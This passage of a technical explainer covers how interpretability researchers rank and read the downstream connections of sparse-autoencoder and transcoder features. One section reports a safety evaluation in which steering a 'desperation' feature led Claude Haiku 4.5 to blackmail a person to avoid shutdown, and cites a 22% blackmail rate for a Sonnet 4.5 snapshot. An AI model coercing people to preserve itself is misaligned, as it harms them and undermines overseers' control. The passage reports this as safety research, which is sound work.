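Laptev and colleagues also tested whether their matches were causal. For features active in layers 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B, they removed the matched earlier features and checked whether the later ones switched off. Removing the closest match worked better than removing a random one of the five closest, so similarity is some evidence of a causal link. In many cases, though, the later feature was as likely to stay active as to switch off when no matched predecessor was left. They take this as a sign that their method misses some causes.

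Another option is to use gradients on particular prompts. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, look for networks of interpretable features that are causally involved in a behaviour. Dunefsky and colleagues describe their approach as a mix of causal interventions and gradient-based approximations to the MLP blocks. A basic gradient-based edge is

edge = *z* × (rate of change of *z′* with respect to *z*)

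where *z* is the source's activation and *z′* is the target's. A virtual weight is also a rate of change, since it is how much the target's input rises for each unit of source activation along the residual-direct route. The difference is that it is constant, whereas the rate between SAE features on either side of an MLP block changes with the text.

Gradient-based edges can reflect how the original MLP block, rather than a transcoder replacing it, responds on the prompt. Computing them requires running the model forwards and backwards on each prompt, which takes much less compute than intervening on every feature separately. The main limitation is that the result holds only for the prompts used. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that matters for a later feature on one input. This doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature,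 or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many inputs gives a more general measure but hides how important the connection is on any one of them.

The most direct approach is to steer the model and measure how its features change, as Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) did in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*. This measurement can include all three routes and the effects of rescaling, so it is closer to what a researcher ultimately wants to know. However, it needs new runs of the model for every vector, and the results depend on the texts and the steering strength. It also doesn't separate the vector's direct effects on features from its indirect ones.

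Measured effects can also be surprising. According to Laptev and colleagues, Chalnev and colleagues found that strongly steering a feature for mentions of London made the model write about fashion, design and exhibitions. Laptev and colleagues built a flow graph for the same feature and found fashion-related features in the earlier layers. They already knew the steering result, so this is an explanation after the fact, not a prediction.

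### Directions that are not features

The virtual weight formula doesn't require the source to be a feature. Anthropic's May 2026 note claims that the analysis of downstream connections should extend to anything a vector in the residual stream can describe. An example is a probe direction, which researchers find by training a simple classifier on the model's activations to detect a concept, such as whether a statement is true. If they add such a vector *v* to the stream at some layer, its virtual weight to a feature in a later layer is *v* · *e*.

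The arithmetic is valid, but the note doesn't report any test of whether the resulting lists are useful. A probe direction is chosen because it separates two sets of examples, and the model may never write along it. If it doesn't, the direction's downstream connections would show what happens when a researcher adds the vector, which is useful for steering, but they might reveal little about how the model normally uses the concept.

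A probe direction also doesn't activate sparsely, as a feature does. The residual stream nearly always has a positive or negative component along it, so a researcher would have to decide when the direction counts as active before weighting its connections by coactivation.

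## Ranking the connections so that unused ones drop out

The simplest way to list a feature's downstream connections is to sort them by virtual weight. Ameisen and colleagues did this for a feature in their 18-layer research model that they labelled "Say a game name". Many of its largest weights, positive and negative, led to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. A few made sense, such as those leading to another "Say a game name" feature and one about Ultimate frisbee.

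### Why a large weight can be meaningless

Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so almost every pair has a nonzero weight between them, whether or not the model uses it. With trillions of pairs, some unused connections have large weights by chance.

Training does little to remove a weight between two features that never activate on the same token. For example, a feature for French recipes might write partly along the direction that a feature for chess openings reads. Every recipe then adds to the chess feature's input. As long as that input stays below the threshold, the chess feature stays inactive and the output is the same as it would be without the connection.

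In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study such connections in very small networks. An interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour and exists because many features share few dimensions. In one experiment, the network had two sets of 100 features, and only features from one set could be active at a time. The weights between the two sets varied more than the weights within each set and included very large negative values, presumably because overlap between features that never fired together did the network little harm.

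Interference weights are a poor guide to what a feature does on ordinary text, but they still describe how the model would respond if the feature were active strongly enough. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Strong steering could plausibly make these weights matter too, because it can push a feature far above its usual activation.

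To find out how common unused weights are, Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features, spread equally over the layers, from attribution graphs of addition prompts. They computed every virtual weight into and out of these features. They then checked about 150 million tokens of the cross-layer transcoder's (CLT's) training data and called a weight unused if its two features were never active on the same token.

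Most of the weights were small, and these were very often unused. A significant proportion of the extremely large positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile, were also unused, so a researcher can't avoid the problem by looking only at the largest weights.

Ameisen and colleagues say this suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because 150 million tokens may not include the rare text on which a connection matters. Large negative weights also need to be interpreted differently, because if a source inhibits a target strongly enough, the two will never be active together even though the connection is working.

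### Weighting by coactivation

One remedy is to study only features that are active in a narrow domain, such as addition. The other is to multiply each virtual weight by a statistic that measures how the two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues define two such scores. For a source *i* and a target *j*, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

ERA = E[*aᵢ* × 1(*aⱼ* > 0)] × *Vᵢⱼ*

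where *Vᵢⱼ* is the virtual weight, *aᵢ* and *aⱼ* are the two activations, and E is the average over all tokens in a body of text. The term 1(*aⱼ* > 0) equals 1 where the target is active and 0 elsewhere. ERA is therefore the virtual weight times the source's average activation, counted only where the target is active. It is what the residual-direct edge between the two features would average if a researcher drew an attribution graph for every token. Signals that attention carries between positions don't count.

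ERA treats a token on which the target is barely active the same as one on which it is strongly active. Weak activations are often polysemantic, so Ameisen and colleagues also introduced a target-weighted version, TWERA:

TWERA = (E[*aⱼaᵢ*] / E[*aⱼ*]) × *Vᵢⱼ*

The fraction is a weighted mean. Both averages divide by the same number of tokens, which cancels out and leaves

(sum of *aⱼ* × *aᵢ* over all tokens) / (sum of *aⱼ* over all tokens)

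The TWERA factor is the source's mean activation across tokens, with each token weighted in proportion to the target's activation on it. The weights add up to 1, so the factor can't exceed the source's highest activation. It is zero if the two features are never active together.

An invented text of ten tokens shows how the scores differ. The source is active at strength 2 on tokens 1 to 4 and inactive on the rest. It has four possible targets.

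| Target | Virtual weight | Where it is active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | strength 1 on tokens 5–6 | 0 × 3 = 0 | 0 × 3 = 0 |
| S | 1.5 | strength 1 on all ten tokens | 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 | 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 |
| Q | 1 | strength 2 on tokens 1–3 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 2 × 1 = 2.0 |
| R | 0.2 | strength 5 on tokens 1–4 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 |

For Q, the products of the two activations add up to 3 × (2 × 2) = 12, and Q's own activations add up to 6, so the TWERA factor is 12 / 6 = 2. For S, the sums are 8 and 10, so the factor is 8 / 10 = 0.8.

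Raw weight gives the order P, S, Q, R. ERA and TWERA both move P from first to last because P is never active together with the source. ERA puts S first because S is active on every token where the source is active. TWERA averages over the tokens where the target is active. S is also active on six tokens where the source is not, which lowers its average and puts Q first.

TWERA's ranking differs from a ranking by how strongly the source pushes each target. On tokens 1 to 3, the source adds 3.0 to S's input and only 2.0 to Q's, so deleting the source there would reduce S's input more than Q's. TWERA ranks targets higher when they are specific to the source's contexts. This probably helps researchers work out what the source is about, but it can also make features that share a context look more alike than their weights are.

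When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the connections of the "Say a game name" feature by TWERA, many more of the top ones were interpretable. The other game feature and the frisbee feature stayed on the list, and many unrelated concepts disappeared. This result comes from one feature, and the researchers judged the lists by eye. The rankings for the two green features in Anthropic's May 2026 note already include TWERA weighting.

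Collecting the statistics takes fairly little compute because few features are active at once. In Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for the 18-layer model, an average of 88 features are active on each token, so there are roughly 4,000 pairs to record per token, compared with trillions of possible pairs in the whole transcoder. Pairs that never appear in the record have a score of zero.

### What the weighting distorts

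Ameisen and colleagues found that many connections with strong TWERA values had extremely small virtual weights. They conclude that TWERA relies heavily on coactivation and changes which connections look important, as well as removing the large interference weights.

If a source is active at strength 2 on one token in 100,000, a target that is active on exactly those tokens has a TWERA factor of 2, while a target that is equally active on every token has a factor of 0.00002. The first target will rank higher unless the second one's virtual weight is more than 100,000 times as large. A weight of exactly zero would still give a score of zero, but with so many features sharing the same space, weights are almost never exactly zero. It is therefore sensible to look at the raw weight alongside the TWERA value, as Ameisen and colleagues do in their plots, and to be suspicious of a high score that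 comes with a tiny weight.

TWERA scores also depend partly on the arbitrary scaling of virtual weights. Rescaling a source doesn't change the score, because the changes to its activations and decoder vectors cancel, but rescaling a target's encoder vector and threshold does.

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object that TWERA is sensitive to the text used to measure coactivation. In the ten-token example, for instance, if the text had contained only tokens 1 to 4, S would have been active only together with the source. Its factor would have been 2 and its TWERA 3.0, which would have ranked it ahead of Q even though the features and weights were the same.

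Golimblevskaia and colleagues instead keep only weights with a z-score above 3 (more than three standard deviations from the mean). To find which tokens activate a feature, they take candidate tokens from its remaining connections to earlier features. They then run the model on each candidate and keep it in the feature's description only if it activates the feature. These descriptions match or beat the usual activation-based ones for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context.

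That check is essential, because the unused weights in the top one in a million would probably pass an outlier test easily. It is harder to apply downstream. Golimblevskaia and colleagues treat the output tokens that a feature promotes as an optional part of its description, because these tokens are noisy and the method can't validate them. Avoiding coactivation statistics therefore removes the need for a large body of text, but it doesn't give a ready way to sort downstream connections.

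The other fault that Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge is that these scores can miss inhibition. Suppose that the source in the ten-token example has a weight of −2 to a target with a threshold of 1, and that other features give this target an input of 3 on tokens 1 to 4. The source subtracts 4, so the target stays inactive. The two are never active together, so both ERA and TWERA are zero, as for the unused connection to P. Yet deleting the source would switch the target on. With a weight of −0.5, the source would subtract only 1 and the target would remain active at 2. If the target is active nowhere else, the connection's TWERA is −1.0. The weaker inhibition therefore gets a score larger in magnitude, while the connection that fully suppresses the target drops off the list.

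A steered feature may change the model's answer mainly by suppressing other features. A TWERA-ranked profile would then leave out the connections that explain the effect.

### Checking the rankings against the loss

A list that looks more sensible to a researcher is only weak evidence that the score has found the right connections. A more direct check is to remove a weight and see whether the model's loss (its prediction error) rises. If it does, the weight was useful. Checking every pair of features in a large model this way would take too much computation, so the two main studies use small models.

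Olah and colleagues used a network for which they knew the correct weights. It had to imitate the computation

*y* = ReLU(*Ax* + *v*)

where *x* holds the activations of 128 features, *A* is a sparse matrix of connections between them and *v* is a constant. But the network could use only 16 dimensions in between:

*h* = *W*(down) *x*

*y′* = ReLU(*W*(up) *h* + *b*)

The product *W*(up) *W*(down) holds the network's virtual weights. Without compression, these could equal *A*. Compression adds interference weights that overlap in size with the useful ones, so no cut-off on size could separate the two groups. Olah and colleagues looked for settings that would produce this overlap because they had seen signs of it in a real language model, where it makes the problem hard.

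They then compared four ways of scoring a weight that take little compute: its size, its expected attribution, its target-weighted attribution and how often it has any effect. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. They first measured how many of the real weights each score recovered at a given precision (the share of selected weights that are real), which treats all real weights as equally important. When they instead added up how much the selected weights contributed to reducing the loss, the results were much more promising, so the scores seem to miss mostly real weights that matter little. They present the note as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in all of its claims.

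In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on its MLP block and computed all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output logits, about 331 million in total.

One of their examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", a neurotransmitter whose name appears in capitals in the training text. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", but the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training set, so any effect the weight has on the output makes the prediction worse. The example is convincing because it involves only tokens and logits, so a badly trained feature can't be the cause of the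 odd connection.

Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises on average when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For a weight *w* that leads directly to an output token, they estimate

effectiveness = ½ *w*² × E[*s*² *p*(1 − *p*)]

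where *s* is the source's activation and *p* is the probability that the model gives to the token. If *p* is close to zero, the weight has almost no effect because the other paths have already ruled the token out. For example, with a source activation of 1, a weight of 4 to a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0008. A weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, a hundred times more.

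The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness removed "utions" from the top of the list and put "T" first and "E" second. The other top tokens were also plausible capitalised continuations.

Sorting by effectiveness isn't always necessary. For one Chinese-text feature, the connections with the largest raw weights were already sensible, and sorting hardly changed them. Sorting can also be insufficient. For a feature that responds to word endings in European languages, especially French, the largest raw weights led to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moved these down, but harmful weights remained mixed in with helpful ones near the top.

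The same pattern appeared in a sample of 1,111 weights from across the model. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, and the most effective ones were all helpful. In each family of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed across a broad range between the two extremes, so effectiveness could not separate them there.

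The researchers then removed weights from the model, starting with the least effective:

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

The full model's loss is 3.38 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A rise of 0.07 nats means that the probability of the correct token typically falls by about 7% of its value. Removing weights in order of size did far more damage at every level of pruning. But when Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the model's virtual weights, about as many as the original transformer has parameters, the model performed much worse.

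Ranking by effect can discard most of the useless connections, but a very large number remain. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, though about 2.4% of the weights would be enough to keep 90% of the total helpfulness. This suggests trusting the first few entries in a downstream profile more than those further down, where a plausible connection and a harmful one can have similar scores.

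It is less clear how far these results support TWERA itself. Turner and colleagues regard ERA and TWERA as proxies for effectiveness, assuming that large effects inside the model carry through to the output. They report that a modified form of expected attribution gives values quite similar to effectiveness, but the modifications include a better treatment of inhibition. Their model also has only one MLP layer, so it has no connections between transcoder features, which are the connections that a downstream profile lists.

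The modification for inhibition is based on what the target's activation would have been without the weight, so it credits connections that keep a feature switched off. This was useful for a feature that is active on newlines in code. The feature's largest positive weights came from positions in the text, but these were misleading because a second route through attention almost exactly cancelled them. The most effective weights were negative, and a list of the largest positive connections would have missed them. Tokens for other kinds of whitespace strongly inhibited the feature, so it responded to the surrounding code only on a newline.

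Another limitation is that both studies measure helpfulness by removing one weight at a time. Two weights may be harmless to remove separately but not together, for instance if each can perform the other's function. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution* that a complete account of *n* components would require testing every combination, which takes 2ⁿ runs of the model.

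They avoid this by learning the ranking. At each training step, their method picks a random number *k* and softly keeps the *k* components with the highest scores, while blending the others with the values they take on a different input. It then adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. Because *k* changes at every step, the method learns a single ordering that should work for circuits of any size. On the hidden test set of a public benchmark for locating circuits, it scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next-best method. Most of these tests concern attention heads, neurons and the links between them on a specific task. Applying the method to a downstream profile would require choosing a task first, whereas TWERA needs only a body of text.

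### Training the connections to be sparse

With the methods so far, researchers try to sort the connections of a finished transcoder. They can also train the transcoder to have few connections. Training a sparsely connected CLT includes learning a mask, which is a table with a 0 or 1 for every virtual weight. A 0 removes the connection on all inputs, and a penalty pushes most entries towards 0, so each feature has to compute its activation from a small set of earlier features.

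The mask should drop connections that never matter, because removing them does no harm, and it can keep useful inhibitory connections. It would then give the list of a feature's downstream connections without needing coactivation statistics to clean it up. But a full mask needs an entry for every pair of features, so training one at the scale of the 10-million-feature CLT would require a way to rule out most pairs in advance.

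Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, go further and make the language model itself sparse by forcing most of its weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then prune the model to find the part responsible for each of several hand-crafted tasks. The resulting circuits often contain neurons that correspond to natural concepts, with a few connections that are easy to interpret. But this requires training a new model, and according to Turner and colleagues' summary, sparser weights make the model more interpretable and somewhat less capable.

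A small circuit may also perform the task well without being the one the model uses. Drori tested this in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026). He trained two-layer sparse transformers on simple stories, reproduced most of Gao and colleagues' main results, and looked for cases where the pruned circuit behaved differently from the full model.

One test gave the pruning algorithm a nonsense task. The circuit had to complete a sentence opening such as "when leo went to the woods," with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, which asks for "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. The difference is somewhat reassuring, but the model should have had no circuit for the nonsense task.

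Other circuits worked differently from the original model. In one case, the full model used an attention head that focused on the name, while the pruned circuit spread its attention evenly over all the words. In another, a node that responded to male names in the full model responded to female names after pruning.

The clearest failure involved prompts with two names, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right answer is "him". Drori pruned the model using only prompts in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was also right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that did well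 on the original prompts, but many of these had learned only the rule based on the second name.

Drori blames the pruning algorithm and doesn't take the results as evidence against sparse training. The algorithm searches for whichever small set of nodes gives the lowest loss, and there may be many such sets. The same concern could apply to learned rankings like Arora and colleagues', which also come from training a mask to reduce a loss. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful because their pruning doesn't optimise the loss directly, although he says somebody should check this. TWERA doesn't optimise a loss either, because it is a fixed formula that isn't fitted to a task.

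But TWERA uses the transcoder's features and weights as they are, including any shortcut that a CLT has learned in place of the model's own steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates such shortcuts in a toy model of Boolean logic, where the true circuit is known. The features at the two ends of a shortcut would normally be active on the same inputs, so weighting by coactivation would leave the shortcut near the top of the list, even though the original model has no such direct connection.

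## Reading the list: from connections to a circuit and a predicted behaviour

A downstream profile is only a list of features, and a researcher has to interpret each of them before the list is of much use. The examples in Anthropic's May 2026 note, together with the way Ameisen and colleagues read attribution graphs, suggest a procedure along these lines:

1. Take the downstream features with the largest positive scores and those with the largest negative scores.
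2. Describe each one from its own top activating examples and top unembeds.
3. Group the features that have the same role.
4. Separate features that push the model towards saying something from features that recognise a context.
5. Write down the circuit that the groups suggest.
6. Choose a prompt on which the original feature should affect the answer and one on which it shouldn't, and steer it on both.

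Suppose that the storm feature has this invented profile:

| TWERA | Active on | Top unembeds | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | "storm" and "tidal" in flood reports | surge, surges | say "surge" |
| 1.7 | "STORM" in headlines | SURGE, Surge | say "surge" |
| 1.1 | "storm", "gale", "typhoon" | no clear theme | recognise severe weather |
| −0.6 | "storm" in "a storm of protest" | of | say "of" |

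The two "surge" features count as one role. The negative score means that the storm feature lowers the input to the feature that promotes "of". These connections suggest a circuit that continues "storm" with "surge" when the storm is real and makes the figurative "a storm of" less likely. If the model normally continues "The coast flooded because of the storm" with "surge", inhibiting the storm feature should change that continuation. It should not change the answer to "The plural of 'storm' is".

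The storm feature has to be active on both prompts. It is inactive on a text about breakfast, so finding no effect there wouldn't support the suggested circuit.

### Grouping features by role

Ameisen and colleagues call a group of features with the same role a supernode. In their acronym prompt, three features active on "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts. The researchers group them into one supernode because only the word's first letter, D, matters for the acronym, and all three features excite the same later features.

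They group features into supernodes by context, by direct effect on the output or by connections, depending on the claim they want to examine. They generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other and to have effects of the same sign on later features. They tried some automatic clustering methods, but none produced all the groupings they needed, and they acknowledge that the grouping is somewhat subjective.

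Grouping also prevents double counting, because transcoders often split one concept into many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, and features seemed to become less general as the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) grew. Ten "say during" features at the top of a profile are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than ten.

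The requirement that effects have the same sign is easy to overlook when grouping features by their activating text. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, an automated pipeline for describing attribution graphs, often found components that respond to the same parts of a prompt but push the output in opposite directions. They worked with the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each pair of neurons, they computed *a*, the similarity of the prompt tokens that drive them, and *b*, the similarity of their effects on the likely outputs. They set negative values to zero and combined the two with a harmonic mean:

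similarity = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is −0.5, the similarity is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.2. With 16 clusters on questions about state capitals, 0.1% of the pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14% to 20% for three standard clustering methods.

### Saying a word and recognising a context

Top unembeds with a clear theme, especially in a late layer, suggest that a feature promotes particular words. Where the feature is active is another clue, because a feature that makes the model say "Austin" has to be active just before that word, while one that recognises "Austin" is active on the word itself. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses this to name features. It measures each feature on a set of related prompts and, if the feature peaks on "is" immediately before "Austin", labels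 it "Say (Austin)" instead of treating it as a feature for "is".

Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B whose main effect is to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". They found this by having the model generate 15 more tokens and measuring the feature's contribution to each one. Its activations alone could suggest a role in grammar instead, because it is active on certain verbs and words like "on".

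A connection to a "say" feature lets the researcher predict which specific word should become less likely under inhibition. A connection to a feature that recognises a context is harder to use, since the researcher still has to find out what the model does with that context.

### Three candidates for "blue"

Goel and colleagues read downstream profiles in this way for the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", which the model answers with "blue". They compared three features whose top unembeds could all be related to blue:

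| Candidate | Top activating examples | Downstream features | Interpretation | Result of inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about blue | naming the colour blue | naming blue | "blue" becomes "red" |
| 2 | seem to be about blue | RGB colour codes | red, green and blue as a set | no change of answer |
| 3 | not specific to blue | not specific to blue | colour in general | no change of answer |

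Downstream connections were most useful for candidate 2. The downstream examples included a typesetting command with the RGB values 0, 0 and 1, meaning no red, no green and full blue. After seeing this, the researchers looked at the feature's own activating examples again and concluded that they were about red, green and blue as a group. For candidate 3, the activating examples were probably enough on their own, since they weren't specific to blue.

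Deleting the general colour feature didn't change the answer, possibly because the feature raises the logits of all colour words by similar amounts. If the logits are 10 for "blue" and 8 for "red", and the feature contributes 3 to each, deleting it leaves 7 and 5. The model still answers "blue", even though the feature considerably raised both logits.

Ameisen and colleagues found a similar division on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One path starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes basketball, football and other sports. Another starts from "Michael Jordan" and promotes basketball while suppressing football. Suppressing either the general "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the logit of "basketball". A prediction should therefore specify which words will become more or less likely relative to each other, because a test that only records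 whether the answer changed can miss a general feature's role.

Goel and colleagues describe the sapphire analysis as qualitative, and a random guess would pick the right candidate a third of the time. They report a prompt on which the feature about green hex codes changes the answer, but they don't report one for candidate 2. A natural test would be to ask which colour the values 0, 0 and 1 produce.

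### Desperation in a blackmail evaluation

Goel and colleagues also applied the method to blackmail, a behaviour that matters for safety. They found several features related to desperation and tested them on Claude Haiku 4.5, a later Anthropic model. In the test scenario, an AI assistant discovers that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail them. Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers wanted to know whether raising a desperation feature would make it choose blackmail instead.

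Only one candidate had downstream connections that suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it. The others connected to features about discussing desperation. The difference can be subtle, since one of the others seemed to connect to features for describing a willingness to act. The two features the note shows side by side have similar activating examples and top unembeds. When the researchers added the "acting" feature's vector to the model's activations, the model blackmailed the person. None of the other candidates had this effect.

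One success shows that steering this feature can produce blackmail in this scenario. The case also shows that features with similar descriptions can have very different effects on behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that the downstream connections identified the right feature for the right reason. The note doesn't report how many candidates there were or whether the researchers interpreted the profiles before they saw the steering results. If they saw the results first, hindsight could have influenced their interpretation, as in the grass example.

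The result also doesn't establish that the feature causes blackmail without steering, when the model normally refuses. The added vector might work by making the model less likely to recognise the scenario as a test. Measuring the "this is a test" features during steering would help check this. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* includes another useful control, which examines whether changing other influential features would have the same effect as changing the group that matches the concept.

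Separate work makes the link between desperation and blackmail more plausible. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) studied representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to CMOtech, a technology news site, an earlier snapshot of that model chose blackmail 22% of the time in a similar scenario. Steering with a "desperate" vector raised the rate, and steering with a "calm" vector lowered it. But the study used a different model and method, so it doesn't test whether downstream connections can identify the right desperation feature.

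### Addition, where the roles can be checked

Nobody can list every text about desperation, but it's easy to list every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues used this to determine exactly when features are active. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" and plotted each feature's activation at the equals sign on a grid, with one number on each axis. On this task, the plot completely describes when the feature is active. The features fell into three main roles:

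- **Operand features** respond to one of the two numbers, for example if it ends in 6 or is close to 30.
- **Lookup-table features** respond to a combination, for example one number ending in 6 and the other in 9.
- **Sum features** respond to a property of the answer, for example that it ends in 5 or is about 92.

The lookup-table features are necessary because a feature can't go straight from the operands to a general sum. Suppose that a feature receives *g*(*a*) from the first number and *h*(*b*) from the second, and is active when the total exceeds a threshold *t*. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, then

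*g*(1) + *h*(4) > *t* and *g*(2) + *h*(3) > *t*

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

[*g*(1) + *h*(3)] + [*g*(2) + *h*(4)] > 2*t*

At least one of the brackets must then exceed *t*, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model needs an intermediate step, which the lookup-table features provide.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", features for the final digits 6 and 9 feed into a "6 + 9" lookup feature, which feeds into features for sums ending in 5. Parallel paths estimate the size of the answer, and the model combines this estimate with the final digit to get 95.

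The researchers tested this circuit by reversing the activations of each group. Inhibiting the "ends in 6" features suppressed the "6 + 9" features and the features for sums ending in 5, but left the estimate of the size mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong final digit. The circuit correctly predicts which part of the answer will change, but not its new value. The 8 would fit the model adding 9 to itself, but inhibiting the "ends in 9" features gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, and Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading much into the exact numbers.

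To see how the features connect across all the sums, they kept only those active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts and looked at the virtual weights between them. Most of the connections made sense given the features' activation plots. For example, features for saying a number that ends in 5 receive input from "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features. Unlike TWERA, this method doesn't require two features to be active together, so it can keep a connection through which one feature switches another off. However, the task must be narrow enough for a researcher to run all, or nearly all, of its prompts.

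Even in this simple domain, the researchers made many mistakes when they labelled features from ordinary text examples alone. They mistook one "6 + 9" feature for a feature about sums ending in 5, because of the text that followed where it was active. Both labels fit 36 + 59 = 95, but they differ on 27 + 38 = 65, where a feature for sums ending in 5 should be active and a "6 + 9" feature should not.

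A downstream profile would probably not have prevented this mistake. The "6 + 9" feature directly promotes outputs ending in 5 and feeds into sum features for that digit, but one would expect the same of a feature that fit the mistaken label. A "7 + 8" feature should also have a very similar profile. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to look at upstream connections or more activating examples, because downstream connections are evidence of what a feature contributes to, not of when it is active.

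Ameisen and colleagues expect labelling to be much harder for something like refusal, where there may be dozens of slightly different features and no complete set of prompts. The distinction between acting on desperation and discussing it probably has the same problem.

### How a claim about a circuit can fail

If a downstream feature has the wrong label, every feature that feeds into it may get the wrong interpretation too. For example, an operand feature for numbers ending in 6 presumably feeds into lookup features for 6 + 1, 6 + 2 and so on. Someone who mistook these for sum features would see connections to sums ending in almost any digit and might conclude that the operand feature had no specific role.

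These errors compound when an interpretation depends on several labels in a row. If each label has an 80% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all three labels in a chain are right only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

WeightLens, one of two methods in the ICLR 2026 paper by Golimblevskaia and colleagues, has this problem with upstream connections, because it builds each feature's description from the descriptions of earlier features. In one case, a feature about insects that live on plants had a strong connection from a feature about questions and FAQ pages. The researchers warn that without the check that each token activates the feature, such noise would compound and quickly make the descriptions worse.

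But the check can also discard connections that are probably real. One feature in layer 3 is active on Python code that draws graphs, and a feature for words like "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to it. These words don't activate the layer 3 feature on their own, so WeightLens drops them. WeightLens produced a validated description for 32.7% of the Gemma features, 58.8% of the GPT-2 features and 25.4% of the Llama features.

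A list can also mislead even when every label is correct, because one feature may take part in several circuits. CircuitLens, the other method in the same paper, samples 100 texts that activate a feature and records which earlier features and attention heads contributed most on each. It then groups the texts by how much their contributors overlap. In Gemma-2-2B, the average number of groups per feature was 1.05 in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21.

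These numbers aren't counts of circuits, because some groups seem to be parts of the same circuit and the results depend on the clustering algorithm's settings. They also describe how a feature becomes active, not what it does next. Still, they suggest that many features have more than one use.

A downstream profile mixes these uses. Under TWERA, a target that matters in one in a thousand of the source's contexts can rank as high as one that matters in all of them. A researcher could then combine two unrelated circuits into one plausible story. Checking which of the listed features are active together on the prompt of interest reduces this risk, although this check will miss features that the source has switched off.

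### Automating the interpretation

Fully annotating one attribution graph can take a researcher one to two hours, so several research teams have tried to automate parts of the work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe features from their activating text and promoted tokens, then sort the descriptions into supernodes. They tested this on questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, for which the model under study first has to identify Texas. Their pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate state or country on 97 of 100 questions. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying them raised it.

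This pipeline ignores the connections between features. That worked for the capitals questions, where the features for Dallas, Texas and Austin have clearly different subjects. On arithmetic, however, Patel and colleagues found the labels too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had established, which fits the "6 + 9" mistake. Descriptions alone seem least reliable when features share a subject and differ only in role, and connection data should help most in those cases.

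The ADAG pipeline uses measured effects as well as text. A language model describes each group from the prompt tokens that drive it and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. For eight groups from the capitals task, Arora and colleagues compared how well these descriptions and human labels predicted the measured values. The automated descriptions predicted output effects better, with an average correlation of 0.81 against 0.65 for the human labels, and the two did about equally well on the input side.

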